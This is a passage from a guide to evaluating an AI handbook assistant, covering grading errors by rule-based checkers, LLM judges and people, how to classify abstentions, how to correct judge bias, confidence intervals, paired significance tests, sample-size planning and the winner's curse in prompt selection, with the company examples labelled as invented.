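| Rule-based check | Looks for "5" or "five" and for 31 March in several formats | Accepts "Five days, and you can ignore the old 31 March deadline" |
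| LLM judge | Compares the response with the reference and the grading rule | Accepts a fluent answer that leaves out the deadline |
| Person | Applies the grading rule | Misreads "31 May" as "31 March" after two hours of grading |

Programs that check short answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. One problem in PHYBench, one of the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, is to find the tension in a rope tied round three balls with a fourth on top. The reference answer is √6P/18, where P is the weight of each ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, but the benchmark's program gave the model no credit. Such mistakes explain most of the failures they reviewed on PHYBench, but few of those on UGPhysics, where a language model helps with grading.

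*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs for checking mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A program may, for instance, reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". The problem got worse with stronger models, because they solved harder questions whose answers the programs often misjudged.

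A program's settings can matter as much as its rules. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) ran four checkers on 31,266 pairs of mathematically equal answers and reported that two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them. A unit after the number, a percent sign or the words "The answer is" could also change the verdict.

LLM judges handle unusual wording better than rule-based programs do, but they often accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judges have even accepted a response that was only a colon. But another model in the survey was too strict, accepting only 2.0% of wrong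 answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Model judges have also been too lenient or too strict on tasks similar to the handbook assistant's. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave its responses an average of 1.44 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, the judge often rejected answers that were right but less specific than the reference, so it put the model's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. The company therefore has to check its own judge's grades against grades given by people.

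Good instructions reduce these errors. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, concludes that writing criteria for each task is the most effective way to bring a judge's grades closer to those of human graders. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges mark down correct answers that the reference answer omits, so a reference answer alone isn't enough. For the longer handbook answers, the experts' lists of what a response must and must not say provide the criteria a judge needs.

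The company can also combine the two methods. Huang and colleagues had a program grade first and a language model check only the answers the program rejected. This recovered about three percentage points of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. This order suits mathematics, where a program can isolate the final answer. It is riskier for the handbook, where the program could accept a response that contains both "five" and "31 March" but is still wrong. Husain and Shankar suggest using code where an objective rule can identify the failure and an LLM judge where the decision takes human judgement.

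Human graders also make mistakes, and some are stricter than others. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) re-examines twelve disagreements between its author and an LLM judge. Five turned out to be the author's errors, three were clearly the judge's and four were borderline.

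### When does a response count as "I don't know"?

An employee asks about carrying over leave and the assistant replies, "I believe it's five days, by 31 March, but please check with HR." One grader could call this a correct answer and another an abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al.) defines an abstention as a response that "refrains from directly answering the question". The response may admit a lack of knowledge, express uncertainty or caveats, or point out what makes the question unanswerable. A partial answer can also count. This definition suits a study of whether models notice uncertainty, but it is too broad for the handbook, because an employee who reads "five days, by 31 March, but please check" will probably take the five days without checking.

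The judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of the responses in a test sample. It found 83% of the abstentions and was right about 86% of the responses it labelled as abstentions. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels about as often (89%), but it found fewer of the abstentions (77%) and was right more often when it labelled a response as one (96%). The judge's instructions also included a label for whether each question was supposed to be unanswerable, with a warning that the label could be wrong. The label may still have biased the judge towards the expected verdict.

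Later judges have agreed with people on between 84% and 98% of responses, though the samples differ too much for a ranking. In several of these studies, the judges mostly erred by seeing abstentions that weren't there:

| Study | Agreement with people | Disagreements in which only the judge saw an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) | 84 of 100 | 10 of 16 |
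| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) | 84 of 100 | 13 of 16 |
| *AgentAbstain* (2026) | 196 of 200 | 4 of 4 |

In the second study, the judge counted 43 abstentions where people counted 33. Most of its errors were on responses that discussed missing information at length and then gave a definite answer. Reasoning models often fail on unanswerable questions in this way. An error of that size would make Model A look much more careful than it is.

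The same judge sometimes treated a valid answer of "No" or "Neither" as an abstention. The judge in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) made the opposite mistake, missing some responses that corrected a false premise with a bare "no". The handbook set has many questions that could lead to each error.

Hedging can also affect the grade for correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges of the time marked hedged answers down, while human graders' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.0%.

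A short rule can settle most of these cases for the handbook set:

1. If an employee could act on the response without finding out anything else, it is a definite answer, however much it hedges. "I believe it's five days, by 31 March, but please check with HR" is correct.
2. If the response answers part of the question correctly and says that it can't answer the rest, it is an abstention. If it leaves out a required part without saying so, it is wrong.
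3. If the response gives a correct answer for every realistic value of a missing fact, it is an abstention.
4. If the response states one assumption and answers only for that case, it is a definite answer. On an unanswerable item this makes it wrong, unless the item's record lists the assumption as acceptable, in which case it is a correct abstention.
5. If the response corrects a false premise, it is an abstention, even if it says only "No, the limit is five days". A "no" in reply to an answerable yes-or-no question is a definite answer.

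The second point refines the rule for the carry-over question, which marks a response wrong if it omits the deadline. An employee who reads "five days, but I can't find the deadline" at least knows to ask about it.

People and LLM judges should use the same rule, and the company should first try it on a few dozen spare responses. The judge in *AgentAbstain* initially missed partial abstentions, such as completing the safe steps of a task and stopping before the problematic one. *AgentAbstain* then added these cases to the judge's instructions before the final check.

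### Checking the judge against a person

To check a judge, a person grades a random sample of the responses without seeing its verdicts. Two rates then describe its errors:

- sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts;
- specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects.

Suppose the company later considers a cheaper model and runs it on 1,200 answerable questions from its log. An LLM judge grades every response as correct or not, with abstentions counted as not correct, and a person also grades a random 200. (These figures are invented too.)

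| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 147 | 3 | 150 |
| Person: not correct | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The judge's sensitivity is 147/150, or 98%, and its specificity is 35/50, or 70%. The judge and the person agree on 182 of the 200 responses (91%), but 15 of the 18 disagreements are in the model's favour, so the judge's total will be too high.

On the other 1,000 responses, the judge accepts 84%. That figure includes 98% of the correct responses and 30% of the incorrect ones, and solving for the share that is really correct gives

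true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.68 = 0.794, or about 79%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The paper also gives a confidence interval that allows for the small number of hand-graded responses. Here it runs from about 73% to 85%. An interval that treated the judge's verdicts as true would run from 82% to 86% and miss the corrected estimate.

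A judge with these error rates overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 94% of the time and understates it above that. It also multiplies every gap between models by 0.68, the denominator of the formula, so a true ten-point difference in accuracy appears as only 6.8 points. As that denominator approaches zero, the judge's grades barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the corrected figure becomes too unstable to use.

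### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The judge grades every response.
2. A person grades a random sample.
3. The team works out how far the judge's average is above or below the person's on that sample.
4. It subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the remaining responses.

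In the example, the judge accepted 162 of the 200 sampled responses (81%) and the person accepted 150 (75%), so the judge's acceptance rate was six points too high. Subtracting six points from 84% gives 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 83%. The person's 200 grades alone would give 75%, with an interval from 69% to 81%. The judge's grades made the estimate somewhat more precise, though the company still had to do the hand-grading.

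*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the formula based on sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it can still work when the hand-graded sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the full set. A company that draws its hand-graded sample at random from the full set doesn't have that problem, so prediction-powered inference suits it better.

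Each model needs its own hand-graded sample, because a judge may miss more of one model's mistakes than another's. A correction based on the judge's errors on Model A's responses may therefore be wrong for Model B's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. The judge was so poor at grading Gemma's answers that no method gave a good estimate.

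### High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Many researchers check a judge on a small sample, report high agreement with people and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and researchers normally set it to give a false alarm 5% of the time. Arawjo (2026) used simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to measure how often these tests report a difference that doesn't exist when run on raw judge scores.

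With rating scales, such as marks from 1 to 5, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The rate returned to normal only above 0.99. With pass/fail grades, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced false alarms, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. This is probably because a judge can have little random error and still slightly favour one model's style. Low random error raises agreement, but it also makes the small bias easier to detect in a test and mistake for a real difference.

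Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 student essays on four topics. Six LLM judges scored every essay, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic (kappa = 0.66). The judges' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). After correction by prediction-powered inference, the judges' scores showed no significant difference either (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of hand-graded essays, the corrected test falsely found a difference 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

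Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the correction automatically. It does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels for each model or version compared, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. It also needs at least 50 judged items. The labelled items must be a random sample and must exclude any the team used to improve the judge's instructions, because those would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

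### When a person should grade everything

Hand-grading is the better choice for comparing Models A and B. Grading all 240 responses at one or two minutes each takes four to eight hours, and validating a judge could take nearly as long. Husain and Shankar advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure, some for developing the judge and the rest for a final test. The handbook set needs verdicts on both correctness and abstention.

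The company would also get less information for its effort. Arawjo gives a formula for how many hand grades a corrected judge is worth:

effective number = hand-graded / (1 − *r*² × (1 − hand-graded / total))

Arawjo advises aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the person's. At that level, hand-grading 30 of a model's 120 responses and using the judge for the rest would be about as informative as 43 hand grades.

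A set this small also contains too few errors to measure the judge's specificity. Model A gave nine wrong answers to the 90 answerable questions, so a random sample of 30 of those responses would include about three. Even if the judge rejected all three, its true specificity could be from about 30% to 100%.

The grader should see the two models' responses to each question together, in random order and without the models' names. This makes it easier to apply the same standard to both. A second person can independently grade all the edge cases and a few dozen other responses to catch mistakes and unclear grading rules.

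Grading by hand takes much longer once the company starts improving the assistant. If it tries 20 versions and runs each three times on the 120 items, a person would need 120 hours to grade the 7,200 responses at a minute each. A model judge can grade them overnight, and for most versions a rough score is enough to decide whether to continue. A person can read the responses whose verdict changed since the previous version, then hand-grade a random sample from each of the last two or three candidates.

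Without that last step, the judge's scores could hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's simulated examples, a developer changes an assistant's instructions to make its writing plainer, which also makes its responses shorter. The judge is biased towards long responses, so it scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one on a 25-point scale. With 15 hand-graded responses from each version, the corrected estimate puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5-point improvement built into the simulation.

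## How many questions are enough?

Twenty to fifty questions are usually enough to find an assistant's most common faults, since a single example can reveal a fault. Measuring error rates requires more examples. Estimating how often an assistant is wrong takes a hundred or more questions, and showing that one good model is better than another can take several hundred.

| Purpose | Items needed, roughly |
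|---|---|
| Find the most common faults | 20 to 50 |
| Catch regressions | At least one for each known fault and important task, often 100 or more in all |
| Check an LLM judge | 100 to 200 hand-graded responses for each kind of failure |
| Estimate an accuracy near 90% to within 5 points either way | 140 |
| Estimate the same accuracy to within 3 points either way | 385 |
| Show that an error rate is below 1% | 300, with no errors at all |
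| Show that a 7-point lead over another model isn't chance | 270 |

The first three rows follow practitioners' advice. The others are calculations that assume the items are a random sample of the questions staff ask and that the result on one item doesn't affect the result on another.

### Finding common faults

hamel.dev's *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) recommends spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 responses after every significant change. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Its reason is that early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which show up even in a small set.

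*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) sets a higher target of 100 varied conversations. It recommends that a person read at least the first 30 before asking an AI agent to look for similar problems in the rest, because the agent's early guesses could bias the reader. It also recommends continuing past 100 until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure.

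If a fault affects a share *f* of all questions, a random sample of *n* questions contains at least one affected question with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of questions affected | 30 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | 63% |

A reader who checks fifty responses will almost certainly find a fault that affects one question in ten, provided they can recognise it. They will probably miss a fault that affects one question in a hundred, so the set still needs hand-written edge cases.

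An LLM judge needs more examples because the team has to measure its error rates. Husain and Shankar want the 100 to 200 labelled responses to include 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures for improving the judge, with the same numbers held back for the final test. In the invented check, the judge rejected 35 of 50 incorrect responses, so its true specificity could be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If it had rejected seven out of only ten, the range would have been 40% to 89%.

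### How precise is a score?

Those ranges are Wilson intervals, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, and let *z* be 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is

centre ± half-width, where

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 18 correct answers out of 20, the centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. It contains every true accuracy that would make a score of 90% unsurprising. If the true accuracy were 70%, scores on 20 items would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a score of 90% would be just under two standard deviations too high. The centre is below 90% because the formula shifts the estimate towards 50%, and the shift is larger when there are fewer items.

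The handbook results in this table are invented, as before.

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Model A, typical questions: 66 of 70 | 94% | 86% to 98% |
| Model A, edge cases: 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Model A, abstentions on unanswerable items: 6 of 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
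| Model B, abstentions on unanswerable items: 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |

With only thirty unanswerable items, each model's interval is wide, but the two intervals are far apart. The company can be confident that B declines such questions much more often than A, even though it doesn't know whether B's true rate is 75% or 95%. The intervals account only for chance, not for any bias from picking items by hand.

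To plan a set, a team can start from the precision it wants. For an expected accuracy *p* and a margin of *h* either way, it needs about

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*².

At an accuracy of 90%, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 140 items, 3 points requires 385, and 1 point requires nearly 3,500. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. Each stratum the company wants to report separately needs enough items of its own, so three strata with 5-point margins would require about 420 items in total if the model scored 90% on each.

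### When the model makes no mistakes

A model that gets 30 out of 30 right may still make mistakes fairly often. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The largest error rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small error rate, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

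*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of questions. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 11%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end instead of 5% at one end.

The rule also works in reverse. To show that a model's error rate is below 5%, a team needs about 60 questions answered without a mistake, and to show that it is below 1%, about 300. If the model makes one mistake, the 1% threshold requires about 475 questions. Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 correct answers without a mistake, far more than a set written by hand would contain.

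### Which interval should a team use?

Many reports use a simpler textbook formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few items, this approximation can be badly wrong. For 18 correct out of 20, the formula gives a range of 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, which would mean the model never fails.

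Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated test results so that they knew each model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then calculated intervals for every set by several methods and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

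The textbook intervals were too narrow, so they contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Bootstrap intervals, which a program makes by redrawing the same results at random thousands of times, had the same problem. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals were reliable at all four sizes. The Bayesian intervals start by assuming that every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then update that assumption with the results. For 18 right and 2 wrong, the Bayesian interval also runs from 70% to 97%.

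The Bayesian method had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they used other distributions, its intervals were too wide for the smallest sets, but the problem soon faded as the sets grew. Intervals that are too wide are also safer than intervals that are too narrow.

Arawjo, whose evalstats software corrects the scores of LLM judges, reached the same verdict on single scores with a separate set of simulations. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true accuracy:

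| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% |

Seven of the 12 true accuracies in these simulations were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the weaker methods do worst. The bootstrap did better on small samples from real benchmarks, at about 86% with 15 items and 95% with 100. But a company will usually test an assistant that is right about 90% of the time or more, so the extreme cases are the relevant ones. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and evalstats gives no statistics below 15.

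The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is another safe choice, though somewhat wider than necessary. For Model A's failure rate on edge cases, it gives the 9% to 49% range quoted earlier, while the Wilson interval gives 11% to 47%.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company gives Models A and B another 100 answerable questions from its log, and A gets 90 right and B gets 83. The Wilson intervals are 83% to 94% for A and 74% to 89% for B. The overlap doesn't settle whether A is better, because comparing the intervals doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions. Anthropic recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question instead.

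| | B correct | B not correct |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 78 | 12 |
| A not correct | 5 | 5 |

Both models succeeded or both failed on 83 of the items, so those items don't show which model is better. Of the other 17, A alone was right on 12 and B alone on 5. If the models were equally good, each of these 17 items would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 12 or more heads in 17 tosses is 7.2%. Doubling it, because B could equally have come out ahead, gives a p-value of about 0.14. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so A's 7-point lead isn't statistically significant. Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free library for such comparisons, uses the exact version whenever the models disagree on fewer than 25 items.

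Arawjo prefers a variant called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong grading, the exact test gave false alarms about 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%, so it missed real differences unnecessarily. The mid-p test gave false alarms 2% of the time and found a third of the real differences, compared with 28% for the exact test. Here it lowers the p-value to about 0.10, which doesn't change the conclusion.

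It also helps to know how large the difference could be. An interval by Bonett and Price adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of items. With *b* items that only A got right and *c* that only B got right, it is

*d* ± 1.96 × √((*s* − *d*²)/(*n* + 2)), where *d* = (*b* − *c*)/(*n* + 2) and *s* = (*b* + *c* + 2)/(*n* + 2).

For 12 and 5, the interval runs from A being about 1 point worse to A being 15 points better. Arawjo disagrees here with Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend a Bayesian method for paired results. In the worst simulated case, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 92% of the time and the Bayesian one 89%. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items. Both are much safer than the bootstrap, whose intervals contained the true difference too rarely even with 100 items.

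The same 7-point lead would be more convincing if A and B disagreed on fewer questions. If A alone had been right on eight questions and B alone on one, the p-value would be 0.04, but if those counts had been 30 and 23, it would be 0.41. Two versions of one assistant usually fail on many of the same questions, so a small set can reveal a smaller difference between them than between two unrelated models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing models question by question can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

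A team therefore has to keep the result for every item as well as the totals. On the 90 answerable handbook items, Model A got 81 right and Model B got 72. If A got every item right that B did, the p-value is 0.004. If B got all nine of the items A missed, the p-value is 0.12. A's lead is significant only if B got at most four of the items A missed. On the 30 unanswerable items, B abstained on 27 and A on six, and the p-value is below 0.0001 whichever items those were.

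#### Choosing a model without proof

A p-value of 0.14 doesn't mean that the models are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can give the probability that one model is better. If the company starts by treating every split of the disagreements as equally likely, a result of 12 to 5 gives a probability of about 95% that A is more accurate on these questions. If the models cost the same and accuracy on answerable questions is all that matters, the company should choose A. It needs stronger evidence if A costs more, or if it wants to publish the claim that A is better.

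The number of items that would give an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference and *s* is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. If *s* is 17%, as in the example:

| True difference | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 130 |
| 7 points | 270 |
| 5 points | 530 |
| 3 points | 1,480 |

If the company gave each model different questions, it would need about 370 for each to detect the 7-point difference, or 740 in all.

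#### Several models, or several looks

Every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With eight models and five sets of instructions, there are 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. If all 40 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level could still produce dozens of false alarms. Arawjo recommends widening the confidence intervals with Šidák's correction. Three models make three pairs, so each interval would use a confidence level of 98.3% instead of 95%. For p-values, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure with fewer than 30 items and usually the Romano–Wolf method with more.

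Such corrections matter even for very large tests. Chandrahas took the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and tested the differences between all 36 pairs for significance. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas compared the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test might have found some of those three gaps significant.

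Adding items until the difference becomes significant also causes false alarms. If a team checks an ordinary significance test five times as it adds items and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checking, but small differences still take many items to detect. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) compared pairs of leading models, adding items until one was clearly ahead. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the entire dataset.

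### Can a few well-chosen items replace many?

Several research groups have tried to shrink large benchmarks to as few as ten items by choosing the most informative ones. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well such small sets rank models. They took stored results for hundreds of models on four benchmarks, cut each benchmark to between 10 and 1,000 items, and checked whether pairs of models kept the same order as on the full benchmark. They called a ranking consistent if it matched the full benchmark's at least 80% of the time.

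With ten items, no method could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. The table shows the smallest gap in accuracy that three of the methods could rank consistently with larger sets:

| Method on MMLU-Pro | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
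| Anchor Points | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |

Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks both group similar items and pick one from each group. Anchor Points groups items by how confident various models are in the right answer, while tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to find faulty items. Both beat random choice for small sets, but Yauney and colleagues found that ranking fairly similar models often took about 250 items, and at that size random choice did about as well. When they compared 32 models of about the same size using 25 items, 51% of the pairs were too close to rank consistently.

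A company that writes its own set can't use these methods, because they choose items based on many other models' results on the full benchmark. Most of the experiments used results from 300 models. The handbook set has no larger version and no stored results, so the company can't pick its most informative items this way or check its ranking against a full test. The figures for random choice are the best guide it has, and they apply only if the company draws its items at random.

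Those figures suggest that about 100 items would put two models 4 or 5 points apart in the right order roughly four times out of five. The handbook set might do slightly better, because models that are right about 90% of the time disagree on fewer items than the models in the study, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 10% to 59%. Detecting a 7-point difference takes more items, 270, because the lead must be statistically significant, which is a much higher standard than coming out ahead. A ranking that is wrong one time in five is good enough for choosing between two models at the same price, but not for claiming that one of them is better.

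### Related items count for less

All these calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, but a team often writes several questions about one rule. If a model misreads "after 90 days" in that rule, it may get several of them wrong, and the team will have counted one mistake several times.

The usual adjustment divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Here *m* is the number of items in each group, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For 120 items in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3,

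120 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 120 / 2.2 ≈ 55.

The set is worth about 55 independent items. A score of 90% would therefore have an interval from 79% to 95%, instead of the 83% to 94% it would have if every question were independent. Writing more questions about the same rules hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of questions about one rule would be worth only 3.3 independent items. The company learns much more from a question about a new rule.

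The effect can be larger. Chandrahas cites work by Miller in which allowing for related results made the uncertainty more than three times the usual estimate. A set with that problem is only as precise as a set of unrelated questions less than a ninth its size.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated sets with groups of five related questions. The textbook formula failed on small sets even with the standard adjustment for groups, and Wilson intervals failed because they treat the questions as independent. Only a Bayesian method that took the groups into account stayed accurate at every size. A team without a statistician can make a cautious estimate by using the number of groups instead of the number of questions in the Wilson formula. For 24 groups and a score of 90%, this gives an interval of about 72% to 97%.

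If a model earns credit only for getting a whole group right, as with the questions about days 89, 90 and 91, the group counts as one item. For the overall score, the company could use only one or two questions per rule and keep the others as regression tests.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same questions again takes less work than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

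Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 items correctly and gets each of the other 20 right half the time, so that its average score is 90%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is

√((0.04 + 0.05/*k*) / *n*)

for *n* items and *k* runs. The 0.04 is the variation between items, and the 0.05 is the variation between runs of the same item.

| Test | Responses to grade | Standard error |
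|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one run | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 items, eight runs | 800 | 2.2 points |
| 100 items, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 2.0 points |
| 200 items, one run | 200 | 2.1 points |

Here, doubling the number of items reduces the standard error slightly more than running the original items eight times. If the model had instead got the same 90 items right and the same ten wrong on every run, repeated runs would not have reduced the standard error.

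A team that repeats the test should average the runs for each item and count each item as one result. Counting eight runs of 100 items as 800 separate results would give an interval of 88% to 92%, but the correct interval for this model is about 86% to 94%.

The better reason to repeat a test is to measure consistency. If a model has a 90% chance of answering an item correctly on each run, it will get that item right in all of eight runs only 43% of the time (0.9^8). To have a 90% chance of eight correct answers, it would need a 98.7% chance on each run. The model in the example, with 80 dependable items and 20 uncertain ones, also averages 90%, but it would get about 80% of items right in all eight runs. The company should report the share of items the model got right in every run, with the number of runs, alongside the average.

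A model that answers an item correctly eight times out of eight could still be wrong up to 31% of the time, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 30 runs, all correct. The company could do that many for the few items where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the notice deadline for parental leave.

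## Why can a high score on a carefully built set still mislead?

A score can mislead even when the questions suit the job and every reference answer is correct. This can happen if the team tried many versions of the assistant, if someone picked the questions because a model had failed them, or if the model had already seen the answers. A confidence interval doesn't account for these problems because it covers only chance in which questions ended up in the set.

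### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose the company writes 20 versions of the assistant's prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every question. It tests each version on the same 50 answerable questions and keeps the one with the highest score. (These figures, like all the company's others, are invented.) If all 20 prompts have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores still differ by chance, and the average best score is roughly

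*p* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.057 = 0.906, or about 91%.

Here *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and *c* is the average highest value among 20 random draws from a standard bell curve. An exact calculation gives 90%, or 45 out of 50. In about 31% of such searches, the winner gets at least 46 right, which puts its entire 95% Wilson interval above the true accuracy.

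This assumes that the 20 scores are independent, but prompts tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the correlation between their results on each question is 0.5, the best score averages about 87%. If they all get exactly the same questions right, picking the best one doesn't inflate the score. Using more questions also reduces the inflation, and 200 questions halve it.

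Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured its size by testing prompts for detecting toxic comments. They scored each prompt by the model's accuracy on whichever group of comments it handled worst, such as those mentioning a particular religion. The best of 36 prompts beat the original by 1.9 percentage points. If none of the 36 had been any better than the original, the best would still have beaten it by 2.7 points on average, by chance.

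Even a real gain may apply to only one model. Across their three tests, Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved results for the worst group with Gemma 3 12B. None of those gains held on two other models, and two of the prompts made at least one of the other models significantly worse. If the company tunes its prompt on Model A and then switches to Model B, it should retest the prompt.

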